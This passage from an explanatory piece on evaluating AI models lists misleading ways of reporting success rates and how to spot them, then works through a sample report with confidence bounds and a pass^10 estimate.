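| Presenting pass@k as a success rate | The score goes up when k does, with the same model |
| Pooling repeated runs of the same tasks | The error bars shrink as runs are added, even if most tasks always end the same way |
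| Testing at one temperature and selling at another | The settings in the report differ from those in the product |
| Leaving out awkward failures | The logs contain more runs than the report counts |
| Running until the result looks good | The number of runs is odd, and no earlier plan explains it |
| Blaming the model for a broken task | Every run fails, however many there are |

Reporting only the best of several evaluations can raise a score as much as a real improvement in the model would, since Bjarnason and colleagues saw identical evaluations differ by up to 6 points. Leaving out failures can distort the result more. Suppose a model succeeds on 19 runs and crashes on three, and the evaluator drops the crashes as technical problems. The lower bound on the success rate is then 0.85, but it would be 0.68 if the crashes counted as failures. Dropping them may be right if the test machine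 caused them, but the evaluator should have written the rule for excluding runs beforehand and should report how many runs it removed.

Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task or the grader is usually at fault. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

### A worked report

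Suppose the developer wants to claim that the 0.9 model would have at least a 0.85 chance of repairing the bug, and plans 300 runs for the reason given above. The report could look like this, with invented results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | If someone ran the model once on this prompt with these settings, the chance that its patch passed the test would be at least 0.85 |
| Model and prompt | A named version without tools; the full text of the wording that names the file and quotes the error message |
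| Settings | Temperature 1, no truncation, a new random seed for each run |
| Success test | The failing test passes and no other test breaks |
| Plan, dated before the first run | 300 runs; the claim stands if at least 266 succeed |
| Separation of runs | A clean copy of the code each time; no stored answers; runs spread over three days |
| Results | 271 successes, 29 wrong patches, no runs left out |
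| Success rate | 0.903 |
| One-sided 95 percent lower bound | 0.87 |

The lower bound of 0.87 is above 0.85, so the runs support the claim. Eighteen successes in 20 runs would have given almost the same success rate but a lower bound of only 0.72.

The developer can use the same record to answer the customer who wants ten successes in a row. The estimate of pass^10 is C(271, 10) / C(300, 10), or about 0.36. Raising the lower bound of 0.87 to the tenth power gives a lower bound of about 0.25, so the developer can say with the same confidence only that the model would have at least a one in four chance of succeeding every time if someone ran it ten times on this bug.
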